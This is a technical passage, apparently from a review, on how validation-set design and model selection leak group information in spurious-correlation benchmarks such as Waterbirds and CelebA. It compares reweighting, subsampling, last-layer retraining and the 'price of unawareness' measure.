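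Choosing a checkpoint by average accuracy on a skewed set keeps the extra conflicting examples from influencing the decision, but choosing by worst-group accuracy does not, for the same reason as with hyperparameters. Another option is to fix the number of epochs in advance. In *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) trained their main networks without early stopping, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The choice of checkpoint for these networks therefore did not depend on a validation set, unless earlier experiments used one to set the number of epochs.

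### Settings copied from earlier papers

Some settings can be traced through several papers. In their 2019 work, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did much better on the rare groups with a very strong penalty on large parameter values. *Just Train Twice* took three combinations of learning rate and penalty from that work and searched only among them:

| Learning rate | Penalty strength | Methods for which it won on Waterbirds |
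|---:|---:|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | Standard training, Learning from Failure |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | CVaR DRO |
| 0.00001 | 1 | Just Train Twice, group DRO |

Three years later, Holstege and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds without balancing the validation set. For the first network of Just Train Twice, they used the 2021 paper's settings, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty of 1. The 2021 researchers had chosen those settings by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set, so the 2024 comparison still used information from that set.

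A method's design decisions can carry information in the same way. The 2021 researchers tried updating the error set during the second stage of training, and re-tuned the hyperparameters for each schedule. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they updated the set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. They concluded that keeping the error set fixed for long stretches was critical, and anyone who now uses the published method benefits from that experiment.

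Changing the validation set can't affect a setting unless researchers tune it again. They would have to repeat the search on the new set, over a range of values not based on the earlier results. The range itself can carry information. The 2021 search on Waterbirds covered only 40, 50 and 60 for $T$, all in the region where the method works well.

A copied setting still conveys less than labelled images do. A learning rate of 0.00001 doesn't specify whether the target is the bird or the background. At most, it reflects a finding that the examples a heavily penalised network gets wrong should be given more weight. Giving them more weight could help with either task, provided that the unwanted feature is easier for the network to learn.

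### Fitting the last layer to validation data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, go further and use the validation set as training data. A neural network classifier consists of many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that combines these into a prediction. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

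1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take a group-balanced subset of the validation set by keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the resulting weights.

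If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$ and the labels $y$ are $+1$ and $-1$, each fit is a logistic regression that minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\right)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The last term penalises the total size of the weights $w$ and pushes many of them to zero. This matters because there are more features than validation images for fitting the weights. On Waterbirds, each balanced subset has $4\times133=532$ images. The researchers use half of the validation set to choose $\alpha$ and then refit on all of it.

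A small amount of data is enough because the frozen layers already represent the bird well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. In another experiment, they stacked two handwritten digits in each image, with a 0 or 1 on top and a 7 or 9 below. The network was trained to classify the bottom digit, which the top digit predicted perfectly in the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%, but refitting the last layer on balanced validation data raised it to about 99%. A network trained only on the top digits reached 92.5% after the same refit, so some of the gain came from features that apply to digits in general.

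The training data in the digit experiment didn't show which digit was the target, so that information must have come from the validation data. Choosing among $K$ finished models can convey at most $\log_2 K$ bits, but that limit doesn't apply here because the new weights can depend on every label in the validation set.

On Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the original network and 91.4% for group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues disclose the source of the improvement in their results table, where a double tick shows that the method uses group labels in the validation set both to train and to tune. They argue that since almost every method uses group-labelled data for tuning, researchers who have such data should use it to find a better model.

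### When balancing the classes is enough

LaBonte and colleagues tested whether refitting the last layer requires group labels. They compared Deep Feature Reweighting with a version that balances only the classes, for example by drawing landbirds and waterbirds equally often regardless of background. Both versions refit the last layer on half of the validation set. Besides the two image datasets and CivilComments, they used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are correlated with contradictions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

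| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Group labels made no measurable difference on Waterbirds but added 13 points on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets with a shifted validation set, so methods that train on that set can improve without explicit group balancing. Because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, sampling the classes equally often makes each group a quarter of the sample. With the same procedure on CelebA, blond men make up about 3% of the sample.

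Restoring the correlation would therefore remove most of this advantage from a method that has no group labels. It would affect Deep Feature Reweighting less, because that method can use its group labels to extract a balanced subset from a skewed set. With the training proportions, the Waterbirds validation set would contain about 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset would shrink from 532 images to about 52.

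Refitting the last layer can also help without any shifted data. LaBonte and colleagues split the training data into two parts with the same skew, trained a network on one and refitted its last layer on the other, balancing only the classes. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all of the data, and they used no group labels, even for model selection. They call the result surprising and unexplained, but it means an improvement from last-layer retraining isn't always evidence of leakage.

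### Waterbirds with a random validation split

Holstege and colleagues gave up the balanced Waterbirds validation set because they considered it more realistic for the training and validation data to come from the same distribution. They also gave it up because, they argued, it favours methods fitted only on validation data, such as Deep Feature Reweighting.

Holstege and colleagues mainly studied importance weighting, which reweights the training data. The usual weight for group $g$ is $p_{\text{te}}(g)/p_{\text{tr}}(g)$, its share of the test distribution divided by its share of the training distribution. If the aim is equal groups, one waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. They argue that this makes the model depend too heavily on the particular 56 images in the rarest group.

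They work out the trade-off for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts, which are $\Delta$ apart. If one group makes up a share $s$ of the training data and $t$ of the test data, the best share to imitate is approximately

$$p^*=\frac{t+\eta s}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2 s(1-s)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, 50 features, $\sigma^2=1$ and intercepts one unit apart, a group that makes up 90% of the training data and 50% of the test data should get a share of about 64%. As $n$ grows, the best share approaches 50%.

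For neural networks, the group weights are found by numerical search. Each step fits the last layer with the current group weights, measures its loss on the validation set, and adjusts the group weights to reduce that loss. This search was applied to five existing methods, and each was run five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Usual weights | Optimised weights |
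|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training with group weights | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Subsampling the larger groups | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3% | 84.9% |

With the usual weights, Deep Feature Reweighting no longer leads. It scores two points below group DRO and about the same as subsampling, which balances the groups in the same way but fits the last layer to training data. One would expect this result if the balanced validation set had been helping Deep Feature Reweighting.

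The size of the effect is much less certain. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 10.6 points lower than in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, but it is also 7.3 points lower on CelebA (81.0% instead of 88.3%), where the validation set was skewed in both papers. Differences in the training recipe could therefore account for most of the drop on Waterbirds.

It is also unclear how skewed the new validation set was. Holstege and colleagues describe a random split, but they report the original training counts for every group, including 56 waterbirds on land. Pooling the original training and validation images and splitting them again in the same ratio would have put about 151 of these birds in the training set. Either they created new validation images with the training correlation, or their table repeats the counts from the original dataset.

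Group labels remained available throughout the experiment. The penalty on the last layer was chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the optimised weights depend on the validation images' group labels. The experiment therefore tests the effect of losing a balanced validation set, but not of losing group labels. Running each method twice with the same recipe and the same number of validation images, changing only how often bird and background match, would give a cleaner estimate of what the balanced set contributes.

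## How to resample or reweight a validation set

Researchers can reproduce the training correlation in a balanced validation set by subsampling the set, drawing from it with replacement, or reweighting its groups. They can also replace the balanced set with a held-out part of the training set. The table shows what each procedure does to Waterbirds. The counts for random draws and for the held-out fifth of the training set are averages, because the exact numbers depend on chance.

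| Group | Training share | Original validation set | Subsample | 1,199 draws with replacement | Weight per image | Random fifth of training set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 467 | 440 | 875 | 1.87 | 700 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 466 | 23 | 46 | 0.10 | 37 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 133 | 7 | 14 | 0.11 | 11 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 133 | 133 | 264 | 1.99 | 211 |
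| Total | | 1,199 | 603 | 1,199 | | 959 |

As before, $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training set. The group has $n_g$ of the $n$ validation images.

### Subsampling without replacement

1. For each group, compute $n_g/p_g$, the largest sample in which that group could have its training share.
2. Take the smallest of these numbers, rounded down, as the sample size $N$.
3. Draw $Np_g$ images at random from each group, rounded to a whole number, using no image twice.

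For Waterbirds, $n_g/p_g$ is 603 for waterbirds on water, 640 for landbirds on land, and more than 11,000 for each conflicting group. The smallest of these values sets the sample size, so the sample has 603 images. It uses all 133 waterbirds on water and discards 596 others, 569 of them from the conflicting groups.

Only seven waterbirds on land remain, so one error changes the accuracy on that group by 14 points. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $m$ images is

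$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 17 percentage points with seven images and 4 points with 133. Suppose one model correctly classifies 60% of waterbirds on land and another 80%. If their errors are independent, the worse model will score higher on seven images about 13% of the time and tie about 16% of the time. With 133 images, it would almost never tie or score higher.

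The score from a single subsample also depends on which seven birds are drawn. Researchers can average the scores from many draws, but that average approaches the score from reweighting, which needs no random draw. Subsampling is more useful when they need a set of images, for example to publish or to fit part of a model.

### Drawing with replacement

1. Choose a group at random, with probability $p_g$.
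2. Choose one of that group's validation images at random, and leave it available for later draws.
3. Repeat until the sample is as large as required.

Sampling with replacement can produce a sample of any size, but repeated copies of an image provide no new evidence. A sample of 1,199 draws contains only about 570 different images. For a model that is equally accurate on every group, the average accuracy over these draws is about as noisy as an average over 427 new images. This is noisier than the average over the subsample of 603, because drawing with replacement adds noise.

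The sample represents the rare groups somewhat better than the subsample does. It has about 14 waterbirds on land, nearly all different photographs, compared with seven. Most of the copies are of aligned images.

### Reweighting

1. Give every image in group $g$ the weight $w_g = p_g/(n_g/n)$, the group's training share divided by its validation share.
2. Add up the weights of the images that the model classifies correctly.
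3. Divide by the sum of all the weights.

The result is $\sum_g p_g a_g$, the weighted average Sagawa and colleagues used to report test accuracy, applied here to the validation set. It uses every image, and two researchers with the same model will get the same score.

The uneven weights still reduce precision. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

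Here $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$. The Waterbirds weights sum to 1,199 and their squares sum to about 2,170, so the effective sample size is about 663. This means the weighted average is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average of 663 images.

Kish's formula assumes that the model's results vary equally in every group. If a model classifies almost every landbird on land correctly, that group adds little noise to the weighted average, even when its weight is large. For a model with accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%, in the order of the table, the weighted average has a standard error of 0.54 points, about the same as with 900 images in the training proportions. The subsample of 603 gives 0.67 points. Kish's formula underestimates the effective sample size here because the model's results vary most in the conflicting groups, which have many images and little weight.

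On CelebA, where the validation set is already skewed, the weights range only from 0.93 to 1.02 and the effective sample size is 19,857 out of 19,867. When the training correlation is perfect, the conflicting groups get a weight of zero, which is equivalent to removing them, as Rao and colleagues did.

Reweighting fails if the validation set has no images from a training group. Luo and colleagues use a version of MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different settings, that has this problem. The training images show cats with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes. All 81 validation images show the animals with shelves, so no weights can make them represent the training data.

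### The weighting rule in practice

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied this rule to Waterbirds when they computed average accuracy for model selection. They wanted to imitate data from the training distribution and avoid "implicit privileged information leakage". They consider access to a balanced set unrealistic, because validation data usually come from the same distribution as the training data.

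They also searched for new hyperparameters instead of copying published ones, to reduce leakage from earlier choices made with group labels. They made an exception for group DRO, selecting it by worst-group accuracy because they included it as a reference method with group labels.

The weights also affected when training stopped. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped a run if validation accuracy had not risen by more than 0.001 in five epochs. With the weights, correctly classifying one more image of a landbird on land raises accuracy by 0.0016, which is enough to keep the run going. It would take 12 more correct images of waterbirds on land to pass the same threshold. Without the weights, any two more correct images would be enough.

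### Holding out part of the training set

1. Shuffle the training set.
2. Set aside a fixed share, such as 20%.
3. Train on the rest and use the held-out images for selection.

Images held out at random from the training set have roughly the training correlation, even if nobody knows what the groups are. *AIM* follows this procedure. On Waterbirds, a random fifth of the training set would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, typically give or take three, so the accuracy on that group would still be very noisy.

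Holding out data also shrinks the training set. Only about 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land would remain for training, while the 1,199 balanced validation images would go unused. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* adds that validation sets split from the training data can fail to distinguish between the models being compared.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the rare images. Researchers divide the training set into, say, five parts and train five models, holding out a different part for each. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) used this procedure on training data where the label and the irrelevant feature matched in 95% of cases. It selected the model with the lowest validation loss in each round, then averaged the five models' performance on a skewed validation set, a balanced test set and a test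 set with the correlation reversed.

On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would be held out once, so a hyperparameter setting's average score over all five rounds would reflect all 56. Selecting a separate model in each round, as the medical imaging paper does, would still base each choice on about 11. Five rounds also take roughly five times as much computation as one.

### Who needs the group labels

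Subsampling, drawing with replacement and reweighting all require the group label of every validation image and the group proportions in the training set. The benchmark's builder therefore needs group labels even when the goal is to hide group information from the method. For Waterbirds, these labels required no extra annotation because the builders chose the backgrounds. With ordinary photographs, somebody has to identify the irrelevant feature and then annotate it, and a team that doesn't know what the feature is can only hold out part of the training data for validation.

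Builders can use group labels to resample or reweight a validation set without releasing the labels, but publishing a weight for each image would reveal them. In Waterbirds, the conflicting images have weights near 0.1 and the aligned images have weights near 2, so anyone could infer the backgrounds from the weights. Builders can avoid this by publishing the list of 603 subsampled images without group labels, or by providing a scoring service that returns only the weighted average.

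Reweighting the score also keeps every image in the validation set, so a method that fits its last layer to that set, such as Deep Feature Reweighting, would still have all 599 conflicting images to learn from. For such methods, the builder has to apply the weights during fitting too, or supply the subsample, which has only 30 conflicting images.

### Why worst-group accuracy escapes the correction

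Reweighting doesn't change a model's worst-group accuracy, because that measure doesn't depend on the groups' proportions. A researcher who selects by worst-group accuracy will therefore choose the same model with or without reweighting.

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights test accuracies by the training proportions to report an average, but selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds validation set.

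Subsampling affects worst-group accuracy only by making it noisier. A model that gets 70% of waterbirds on land right has an 8% chance of getting all seven in the subsample right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on the group. A larger hyperparameter search therefore makes it more likely that the selected model was just lucky.

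In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods for correcting shortcuts. They deliberately used little data and a very strong correlation, which they kept in the validation set. They found that having so few rare-group examples made both model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

They kept the correlation to reflect conditions in fields such as medical diagnosis, where data are scarce. They argue that earlier evaluations, including those of group DRO and Just Train Twice, had plenty of rare-group validation examples and so overestimated how well the methods would work in practice. This objection is different from leakage, because a team that is entitled to use group labels could still have too few examples to use them well.

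Estimated group labels may not help much in this situation. Delzer and Bender tested the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of what a model relied on. The clustering worked poorly when the groups were very unequal or the features were complex. Reweighting a validation set with such estimated labels would carry those errors into the weights.

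### Making a balanced set from skewed data

Conversely, researchers can build a balanced set from skewed data. The simplest way is to cut every group to the size of the smallest. Deep Feature Reweighting does this with validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues did it with training data in their 2020 paper on large networks. This leaves $4\times182=728$ of the 19,867 images in the CelebA validation set, and would leave 28 of the 603 in the skewed Waterbirds subsample.

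Balancing by group adds privileged information, which is fair if the method's designers say openly that it needs group labels.

A single balanced draw discards most of a heavily skewed dataset, and the result can depend on which images remain. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reduces this risk by averaging over ten draws, as Deep Feature Reweighting does. It chooses the strength of the penalty on the weights by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate part of the group-labelled data.

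Rudner and colleagues keep all the images in the portion used for fitting and reweight them, going beyond equal groups. The weights are based on

$$\left(\frac{n}{n_g}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on small groups. They describe $\gamma=1$ as group-balanced, which is correct if the formula gives the weight of each image. On that reading, their choice of $\gamma=1.5$ for CelebA raises blond men from 0.9% of the images to about 65% of the total weight.

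For Waterbirds they chose $\gamma=4$ and reported that weighting small groups beyond equality improved worst-group accuracy. But this validation set already balances land and water backgrounds within each class, so the extra emphasis falls on the smaller class. The waterbird class gets about 98% of the weight, split evenly between the two backgrounds. The improvement therefore didn't come from further correcting the link between bird and background.

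### Generating a balanced validation set

Luo and colleagues tried to get the benefits of a balanced set without group labels, by generating the images. Their method, SAGE, builds the set as follows:

1. Within each class, cluster the training images using features from CLIP.
2. Give each cluster an invented word, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the class name with that word.
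3. Merge clusters whose invented words have acquired nearly the same meaning.
4. Generate the same number of images for every merged cluster.

Each generated image's class label comes from its prompt. To test the generated sets, Luo and colleagues trained a standard network on the original training data, then refitted its last layer to either generated images or real validation images balanced using group labels. They tried three sizes of generated set for each dataset. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over three runs, with the number of images used for the refit in brackets.

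| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original network) | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real, balanced by group | 89.7% (532) | 62.8% (728) | 69.5% (68) |
| Generated, small set | 84.1% (312) | 80.2% (376) | 62.6% (44) |
| Generated, medium set | 88.6% (468) | 82.6% (564) | 68.5% (88) |
| Generated, large set | 85.9% (624) | 79.5% (752) | 73.4% (132) |

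On Waterbirds, the best generated set came within 1.1 points of the real one, a gap that could be sampling noise on the test images. On CelebA, the best generated set scored almost 20 points higher than the real one. Luo and colleagues say that generated sets consistently gave substantial gains over the original network, but the smallest generated set for MetaShift lowered the network's accuracy by 1.6 points. Picking the best of three sizes by test accuracy also slightly inflates the results for generated images.

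Luo and colleagues offer two explanations for the CelebA result. Balancing many clusters may control variation that four broad groups miss, for example when most images in a group look alike. Random subsampling may also have harmed the real set, which kept only 182 of the 8,535 dark-haired women. Deep Feature Reweighting normally limits this problem by repeating the subsampling and penalising large weights, but they did neither for real or generated images.

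The real images were therefore at a disadvantage. With its usual repeated subsampling and penalty, Deep Feature Reweighting reaches 88.3% on CelebA, according to the same paper's main results table. That is higher than both the 82.6% from generated validation images and the 85.7% from the full SAGE method, which also adds generated images to the training set. The experiment shows that generated images can work well for refitting, but not that they are better than real images with group labels. A fairer comparison would use repeated subsampling and the penalty for both.

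SAGE can do this without group labels partly because the training set already contains exceptions to the correlation. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues found two clusters of 25 training images each in which the bird and background conflicted. Generating as many images for each of these clusters as for any other makes conflicting examples much more common. If the training correlation were perfect, SAGE would have no such clusters to expand.

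The clusters match the irrelevant feature better on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues found that 93.7% of Waterbirds images have the most common background in their cluster, and 98.2% of CelebA images have the most common gender in theirs. Putting each class in a single cluster would already give 86.0% on Waterbirds, but only 58.0% on CelebA.

Luo and colleagues say that SAGE's pipeline doesn't use the benchmark validation sets, but someone still had to choose its settings. The threshold for merging clusters is 2.5 times the average similarity on Waterbirds and 4 times on the other two datasets, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose these values. The classifier's training settings come from the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds.

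## What a skewed validation set selects

Once the spurious correlation is restored in the validation set, average accuracy no longer shows which feature the benchmark's designers intended. Researchers still need a way to rank candidate models, but average accuracy on a skewed set tends to rank models that use the shortcut highest. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, this happens because these models score well on any data with the same correlation, and because average accuracy can fall temporarily as a network stops relying on the shortcut, which may end training too soon.

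### Why shortcut models come out ahead

Methods that correct shortcuts often lose a little accuracy on aligned examples and gain much more on conflicting ones, but their average accuracy on a skewed set usually falls. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that if a setting makes such a method behave like standard training, that setting will probably get the highest validation accuracy, and researchers will choose it.

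Their own search over $q$ for Learning from Failure fits this account. The method moves closer to standard training as $q$ approaches zero. They tried seven values between 0.05 and 0.95, and average validation accuracy was highest at 0.05, the smallest, on five of six datasets. On Waterbirds, 0.75 did best on the test set.

Their appendix gives the selected $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for Just Train Twice on CelebA as 1, which would make the method identical to standard training. But 1 is not among the values they say they tried, so this may be a misprint.

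Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, show how far validation accuracy can drift from test accuracy in a medical task. They trained networks to tell breast MRI slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. In one version of the data, every training and validation slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. In another version, the tumour slices faced up and the others faced down. The test patients had no such correlation. For each version, the researchers searched over optimisers, learning rates and penalties, and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

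| Feature that predicts the label in training and validation | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (largest random sample) | 76% | 82% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

A network that recognised tumours as well as the one in the first row would probably have scored about 76% on the scanner validation set, more than 20 points below the shortcut network, and so would not have been selected. Won and colleagues repeated the scanner and orientation experiments ten times with different patients, and each time validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few epochs while test accuracy stayed near 50%. They report only the selected networks, so we can't tell whether the search ever produced a better one.

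### The dip that can stop training early

To see what happens after a network has learned the shortcut, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds for 50 epochs without early stopping. For part of the run, accuracy on conflicting validation images kept rising while accuracy on aligned images fell. Aligned images carry most of the weight in average accuracy, so it fell too. Accuracy on aligned images later recovered.

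Some invented numbers show why this matters for early stopping:

| Stage of training | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Average, 95% aligned | Average, 50% aligned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the dip | 99% | 40% | 96.1% | 69.5% |
| During the dip | 97% | 60% | 95.2% | 78.5% |
| After the dip | 99% | 65% | 97.3% | 82.0% |

Suppose a team stops training after five epochs without improvement. If the dip in the average on a skewed validation set lasts longer than that, the team stops and keeps the first network, although the third is better on both sets. On a balanced set the average does not dip, so training continues.

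A team can fix this problem fairly easily by waiting longer before stopping, or by training for a fixed number of epochs and then picking the best checkpoint, as Rao and colleagues did in their bounding-box experiments. Neither change helps if the final network has lower average accuracy than a shortcut network. The evidence for the dip comes from one architecture on one dataset, so it's unclear how often dips happen or how long they last.

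### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a measure of what a method loses when nobody has group labels for model selection. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of candidate hyperparameter settings, $W(\gamma)$ the worst-group test accuracy of a model trained with setting $\gamma$, and $\hat\gamma$ the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. The price of unawareness is

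$$\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma} W(\gamma)}{W(\hat\gamma)}.$$

We divide the best candidate's worst-group accuracy by that of the candidate selected for its average accuracy. The ratio is 1 when the selected candidate is also the best one. A ratio of 1.5 means that the best candidate's worst-group accuracy was one and a half times that of the selected one.

They computed the price for standard training and three correction methods. Two were Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice. The third was MaskTune, which has three steps:

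1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Use a heatmap of each training image to find the parts the network relied on most, and mask them.
3. Train the network for one more epoch on the masked images, so that it has to find other features.

MaskTune's main hyperparameter is a threshold on the heatmap, which determines how much of the image to mask.

For Waterbirds, every network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. A grid search covered eight combinations of learning rate and penalty for standard training, seven values of $q$ for Learning from Failure, 25 combinations of $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for Just Train Twice, and seven thresholds for MaskTune. The three correction methods reused the learning rate and penalty chosen for standard training. The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds, weighted the validation images to imitate the training proportions, and chose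 the setting with the highest average validation accuracy.

The table gives the results on Waterbirds. The paper doesn't report the best candidate's accuracy, so the values in that column are approximate. Each is the selected model's accuracy multiplied by the ratio of the best candidate's accuracy to the selected model's.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, selected | Worst-group accuracy, mean of candidates | Worst-group accuracy, best candidate | Price | Average accuracy, selected |
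|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 46% | 1.03 | 97.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 68% | 1.32 | 97.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | 60% | 1.36 | 97.7% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 54% | 1.53 | 98.2% |

Just Train Twice does no better than standard training, even though one of its 25 settings would have been about 15 points better. MaskTune has the highest average accuracy in the table but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

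For all three correction methods, the selected setting scored below the mean of the candidates, by half a point for Learning from Failure, 5 points for Just Train Twice and 11 points for MaskTune. Choosing a setting at random would, on average, have done at least as well as running the full search and comparing validation scores. However, this result covers only one selected setting per method, and the pattern was less consistent on the other datasets. On two sets of coloured digits, for example, selection did slightly better than the mean for Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, and much better for MaskTune.

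MaskTune doesn't quite fit the explanation that selection favours settings close to standard training. On Waterbirds, selecting by average accuracy led to the lowest threshold, which masks the most. If the first network's heatmaps often covered the bird, heavy masking would have hidden the bird and left the background, and the last epoch would have strengthened the shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues similarly attribute MaskTune's poor results on two other datasets to masking that removed relevant features. So a skewed validation set can also favour a setting that makes the model rely on the shortcut even more than standard training does.

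Computing the gap in test score between the best candidate and the selected one requires the test set and its group labels, so the gap can help compare methods on a benchmark but can't help choose a model. It also depends on the list of candidates. If the selected setting stays the same, adding candidates can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged, and the maximum of many noisy test scores tends to be too high.

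The ratio of the best candidate's worst-group accuracy to the selected model's also doesn't show how accurate either model is. Standard training has a ratio near 1 on Waterbirds because even its best setting does badly. Learning from Failure has a ratio of 5.26 on one of the coloured-digit datasets, but its selected model had a worst-group accuracy of 3.0%, so its best candidate would have reached only about 16%.

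### TAB, a method with nothing to select

If selection is the problem, one response is to design a method with no settings of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call theirs Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation, or TAB:

1. Train a network in the standard way and record the loss on every training example at every epoch.
2. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
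3. Add random copies of examples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other one.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged training set.

Just Train Twice requires choosing when to collect the first network's mistakes. TAB avoids that choice because the complete loss history shows which examples took longer to learn, even after the network has memorised them.

On Waterbirds, TAB reached 55.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 44.9% for standard training and 51.1% for Learning from Failure. Group DRO, which had group labels for training and selection, reached 68.5%. On CelebA, where all the networks trained on only 15% of the usual training set, TAB and Learning from Failure both scored 40.0%, compared with 34.8% for standard training. Group DRO scored 85.7%.

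TAB's price of unawareness is 1 on every dataset because it has only one candidate, so the candidate it selects is always its best. Judging by the approximate Waterbirds figures, the best setting of Learning from Failure would have beaten TAB by about 12 points, and the best setting of Just Train Twice by about 5. TAB wins this comparison because the other methods' best settings were hard to find without group labels.

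TAB also involves some selection. It uses the learning rate and penalty that gave standard training the best average validation accuracy, and validation accuracy determines when its second network stops training. The number of clusters is also a setting, although the researchers fixed it at two. A figure that included these choices could be above 1.

It's also a little unclear how well TAB rebalances the data. According to the paper, conflicting examples rise from 5% of the Waterbirds training set to 66% of the enlarged one. The method as described can't raise the share much above half, because the larger clusters still supply half of the enlarged set after step 3, and nearly all their examples are aligned. The 66% may describe only the smaller clusters, in which case conflicting examples would make up roughly a third of the enlarged set, which is still a large increase. The clustering found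 about 41% of the conflicting examples.

TAB takes less time than a search. At its slowest, TAB took about 2.5 times as long as standard training. On a coloured-digit dataset, the full search for Just Train Twice took 14.8 times as long as TAB.

### When better validation accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

Choosing models by accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data, which comes from the same distribution as the training set, would be harmless if the same models also did best on shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. Several large comparisons of networks suggested that they usually do. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for exceptions.

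An inverse relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data is likely when a feature that helps on the training distribution is misleading on the shifted one. Standard training then teaches the model to rely on that feature, which raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers accuracy on the shifted data. This condition is called misspecification. It differs from underspecification, where several features predict the training labels equally well, so models with the same in-distribution accuracy perform differently on shifted data.

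The hypothetical models X and Y from earlier show the same conflict, since X scores higher on a skewed validation set and Y scores higher on a balanced one. Both sets select the same model when it is better on both aligned and conflicting examples, for instance because it trained for longer.

Teney and colleagues draw their main evidence from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The task is to detect breast cancer metastases, and the images look different between hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 last layers with an added penalty that makes models rely on different features.

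For most of the ten networks, retraining for more epochs raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy on the shifted test images. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed the pattern more clearly. Their accuracy on the shifted images first rose with in-distribution accuracy, then fell as they fitted the training distribution more closely, so the model that was most accurate on the shifted images was not the most accurate in-distribution.

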